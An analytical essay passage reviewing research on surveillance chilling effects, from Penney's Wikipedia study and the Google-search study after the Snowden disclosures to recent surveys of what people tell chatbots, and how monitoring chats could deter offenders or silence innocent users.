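β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the disclosures. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures the immediate drop. β₃ measures how much the monthly growth changed. A lasting chill should make both β₂ and β₃ negative.

The article on Hamas distorted the results because it had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without it, views immediately dropped by about 694,000, or just under a quarter, and the trend changed from a gain of 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000. With the article included, the immediate drop was larger, but the change in trend was no longer statistically significant. Excluding the article is reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting chilling effect depends on doing so.

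English Wikipedia overall also lost about 15% of its views that June, so Penney needed comparison groups. The main test used the 30 terrorism articles that online raters had found most sensitive, after removing one outlier. These lost 26% of their views, while articles on security agencies lost 19% and articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, lost 2%. Penney describes the drop for the security articles as statistically insignificant, but the accompanying table lists a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. After a correction for similarity between neighbouring months, the drops were 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security articles. The drop for the terrorism articles was therefore 7 to 18 percentage points larger than for the security articles, depending on the method.

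### The government's objections

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 and later relied on Penney's analysis. The Justice Department hired a statistician to challenge it. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (Salzberg, 2019) pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their peak before May 2013. Total views, excluding the Hamas article, had peaked in April. Penney's model assumes a single break in June, so a decline that began earlier can be mistaken for an effect of the disclosures. The four most-read articles were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, and views of the Iran article had been falling erratically since January 2012.

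Some of these objections are weak. A single news story can determine an article's peak month, so early peaks don't rule out a later chilling effect. Salzberg also complained that only half of the months fell inside the model's 95% confidence interval, but a confidence interval around a trend line normally shows the uncertainty about the line, not the range in which individual months should fall. Penney (2019) replied in *Second Penney Declaration* that studies of this kind usually combine their data, and that the scale on Salzberg's graph, which ran to 600,000 views, hid most of the articles.

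The April peak is a more serious problem. The Boston Marathon bombing took place on 15 April 2013, and public interest in terrorism would probably have faded by the summer even if Snowden had leaked nothing. Articles about bridges would not show that decline. The choice of topics matters too, because few people would be nervous about reading an encyclopaedia entry on Nigeria. Penney's 30-article test leaves out Nigeria and the other three country pages, which removes the problem with topics but not the effect of the news.

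It is also unclear how long any chilling effect lasted. Salzberg added data up to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the levels before June 2013, although ten months of data were missing and the later counts came from a different source. The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

### Google searches in eleven countries

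Marthews and Tucker collected weekly data on 282 Google search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners during 2013. The terms came from the same department's list, Google's most popular searches, and a list of embarrassing topics suggested by people at a start-up centre in Massachusetts. Nearly 6,000 online raters each judged how likely one term was to get them into trouble with the American government or a friend.

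Google reports the popularity of a search term on an index from 0 to 100. After the disclosures, terms more likely than average to get the searcher in trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other terms, from an average of 13. In the United States alone, they fell by 3.3 points. Terms likely to cause trouble with a friend also fell slightly in the other countries, but not in the United States.

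This study accounts better for changes in the news. The drop was still there when Marthews and Tucker compared only the five weeks before the disclosures with the five weeks after, a ten-week period that began more than two weeks after the Boston bombing. The full-year analysis showed no effect when they ran it on 2012 data with a pretend disclosure in June. The drop also remained after they controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA, though that wouldn't correct for a change in coverage of terrorism.

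The index measures a term's share of searches, not the number of people searching. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the American change "small but definite" and noted that total searches kept increasing. Some people may also have searched elsewhere. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew that year but ended it with only 0.4% of Google's traffic.

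The two studies used different data and have different weaknesses, so together they make a modest chilling effect likely. The effect lasted for months, but may not have lasted longer.

### Opinions and self-reports

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism professor, tested whether surveillance affects what people are willing to say. She showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on Islamic State in Iraq, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Among participants under surveillance, those who supported surveillance spoke up more when they thought the majority agreed with them, and less when they thought they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated it showed a similar but weaker pattern. Researchers call this a spiral of silence, because a view that people hide looks rarer than it is, which gives others a reason to hide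 it too.

If the result holds for chatbots, someone who thinks scanning for threats is reasonable might still avoid asking about an unpopular political view. But Stoycheff tested reactions to one public post, whereas a chat has no audience of friends. In a Pew poll reported in The Week's *Poll*, 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA story in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it. Fear of an argument with acquaintances could explain that gap as easily as fear of the government.

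People's own accounts are weaker evidence, because surveys don't observe behaviour and people may not notice that they have become more cautious. In a survey that Marthews and Tucker cite, 28% of responding members of the writers' organisation PEN said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. Writers may be warier of surveillance than most people. In a July 2013 Pew survey, which Marthews and Tucker also cite, 50% of Americans approved of the programmes disclosed by then and 44% disapproved.

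The fear can spread between people. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) found that people held back when someone else in their social network had received a legal notice. News of an arrest such as the one in Florida might also make Claude users who have never threatened anyone hold back, although most of them don't know the woman who was arrested.

This evidence is more informative about surveillance by governments than by companies. None of the results separates the effect of algorithmic profiling from that of state surveillance. Some users may mind software less than a human reader, while others may mind it more because they can't dispute the score it gives them.

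### What people tell chatbots

Many people are very open with chatbots. In a survey for DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users said they told chatbots things they kept from other people, as did 56% of AI enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo has an interest in that finding because it sells privacy products, but academic work points the same way. *Disclose with Care* (2026) had 188 people discuss a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot and found that oversharing was common. When participants could edit their transcripts afterwards with help from AI, they disclosed fewer identifying details. They had apparently shared some details carelessly, and a reminder about privacy might reduce such carelessness without much loss.

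The loss could be greater for people in distress. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people who had recently had mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts. They most often turned to AI because they feared that telling a person would burden people they loved, lead to judgement, or set off consequences they couldn't control. Lack of access to care was a less common reason.

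Human review could bring those drawbacks back. OpenAI's published standard for contacting the police does not cover a suicidal user who threatens nobody else, but that will reassure her only if she knows the standard and believes OpenAI will follow it. The survey shows why people came to chatbots, but not how many would leave or say less if they expected a stranger to read their messages.

Some women fear legal trouble if they ask an AI system about abortion. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants worried that the government could see their conversations about sexual and reproductive health. Some thought that their location or certain words could get a chat flagged as criminal. Others saw little risk, and one described a user with such questions as "just a normal human being asking" about health. A woman who worries may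 still ask her question, so these interviews don't measure how much anyone withheld.

Other studies use imagined situations. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people how willing they would be to seek emotional support from a chatbot with a given privacy control, such as on-device processing. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) collected 9,000 judgements from 300 people about acceptable uses of chatbot data. Both ask what people think of a practice, which may differ from what they type when they use a chatbot.

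The experiment that would come closest to measuring how much people hold back would tell a random half of users that staff might read their chats and report them, then compare what the two groups wrote. None of these studies did this, and no published study seems to have done it for health, politics or security research. Security researchers might react quite differently from patients, because their chats may contain clients' secrets as well as their own.

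An AI company could run the experiment, since it already has software that sorts chats by topic. But it would have to decide whether to tell half of its users less about a review that applies to everyone, and the warning might stop someone from asking for help.

### Why total usage can't settle it

Chatbot use can grow even while people hold back on sensitive subjects, so growth doesn't show that monitoring has no effect on them. Suppose 100 million users each send 100 messages a month, one of which is about something sensitive. A year later the service has 130 million users, but the average user sends a sensitive message only every other month. Total messages have risen by 29%, from 10 billion to about 12.9 billion a month, while sensitive messages have fallen by 35%, from 100 million to 65 million.

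Counting only sensitive messages would help, but not enough. If the number of users had doubled instead, there would still be 100 million sensitive messages, even though the average user was sending half as many. New users may also differ from old ones. Some people will keep asking but hide their reasons, for example by saying a question is for a friend or a short story. A count by topic would not show this, and reviewers would find it harder to tell an embarrassed user from a wrongdoer with a cover story.

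### Who goes quiet and who leaves

Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that some people should hold back. If a man planning to kill his ex-girlfriend doesn't ask ChatGPT for help because he knows he is watched, monitoring has deterred him, and preventing one murder could outweigh many questions going unasked.

The studies from 2013 can't show whether surveillance deters offenders, because offenders are so rare that even highly successful deterrence would barely change the traffic. Suppose 1,000 would-be bombers had each been reading ten articles a month from Penney's study, and the disclosures made them stop. That would account for 10,000 of the 694,000 lost views, or 1.4%. Almost everyone else who stopped reading would have been harmless, yet the deterrence might still have been worthwhile.

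Deterrence and chilling effects both depend on users knowing that they may be watched. If a company monitors its users without telling them, the monitoring won't discourage someone planning a crime or a novelist researching one. A widely reported arrest may discourage both.

Others may move to a service that doesn't review chats, or run a model on their own computer. People planning a crime have a strong reason to move, but so do people who want to talk about suicide without a stranger reading it. The invented chatbot service from the first section, with 1,000 planners among 100 million accounts, illustrates how these moves would affect a detector.

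| What changes | Planners flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Half of the planners leave | 450 | about 100,000 | 0.4% |
| Half of the innocent people who would trigger a flag hold back | 900 | about 50,000 | 1.8% |
| Both | 450 | about 50,000 | 0.9% |

In the third row, the detector's precision doubles because innocent people are holding back, which a company could mistake for an improvement in the software. In the last row, precision returns to its original level, but the company can no longer see half of the planners, and tens of thousands of harmless people are censoring themselves.

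To learn which of these had happened, the company would need to know why people left or changed what they wrote. It could survey former users, but a planner has no reason to answer honestly. Troubled users who leave the chatbot may be better off if they turn to a friend or a doctor instead. If they move to an unmonitored model, they may write more freely, but nobody will be there to notice if they are in danger.
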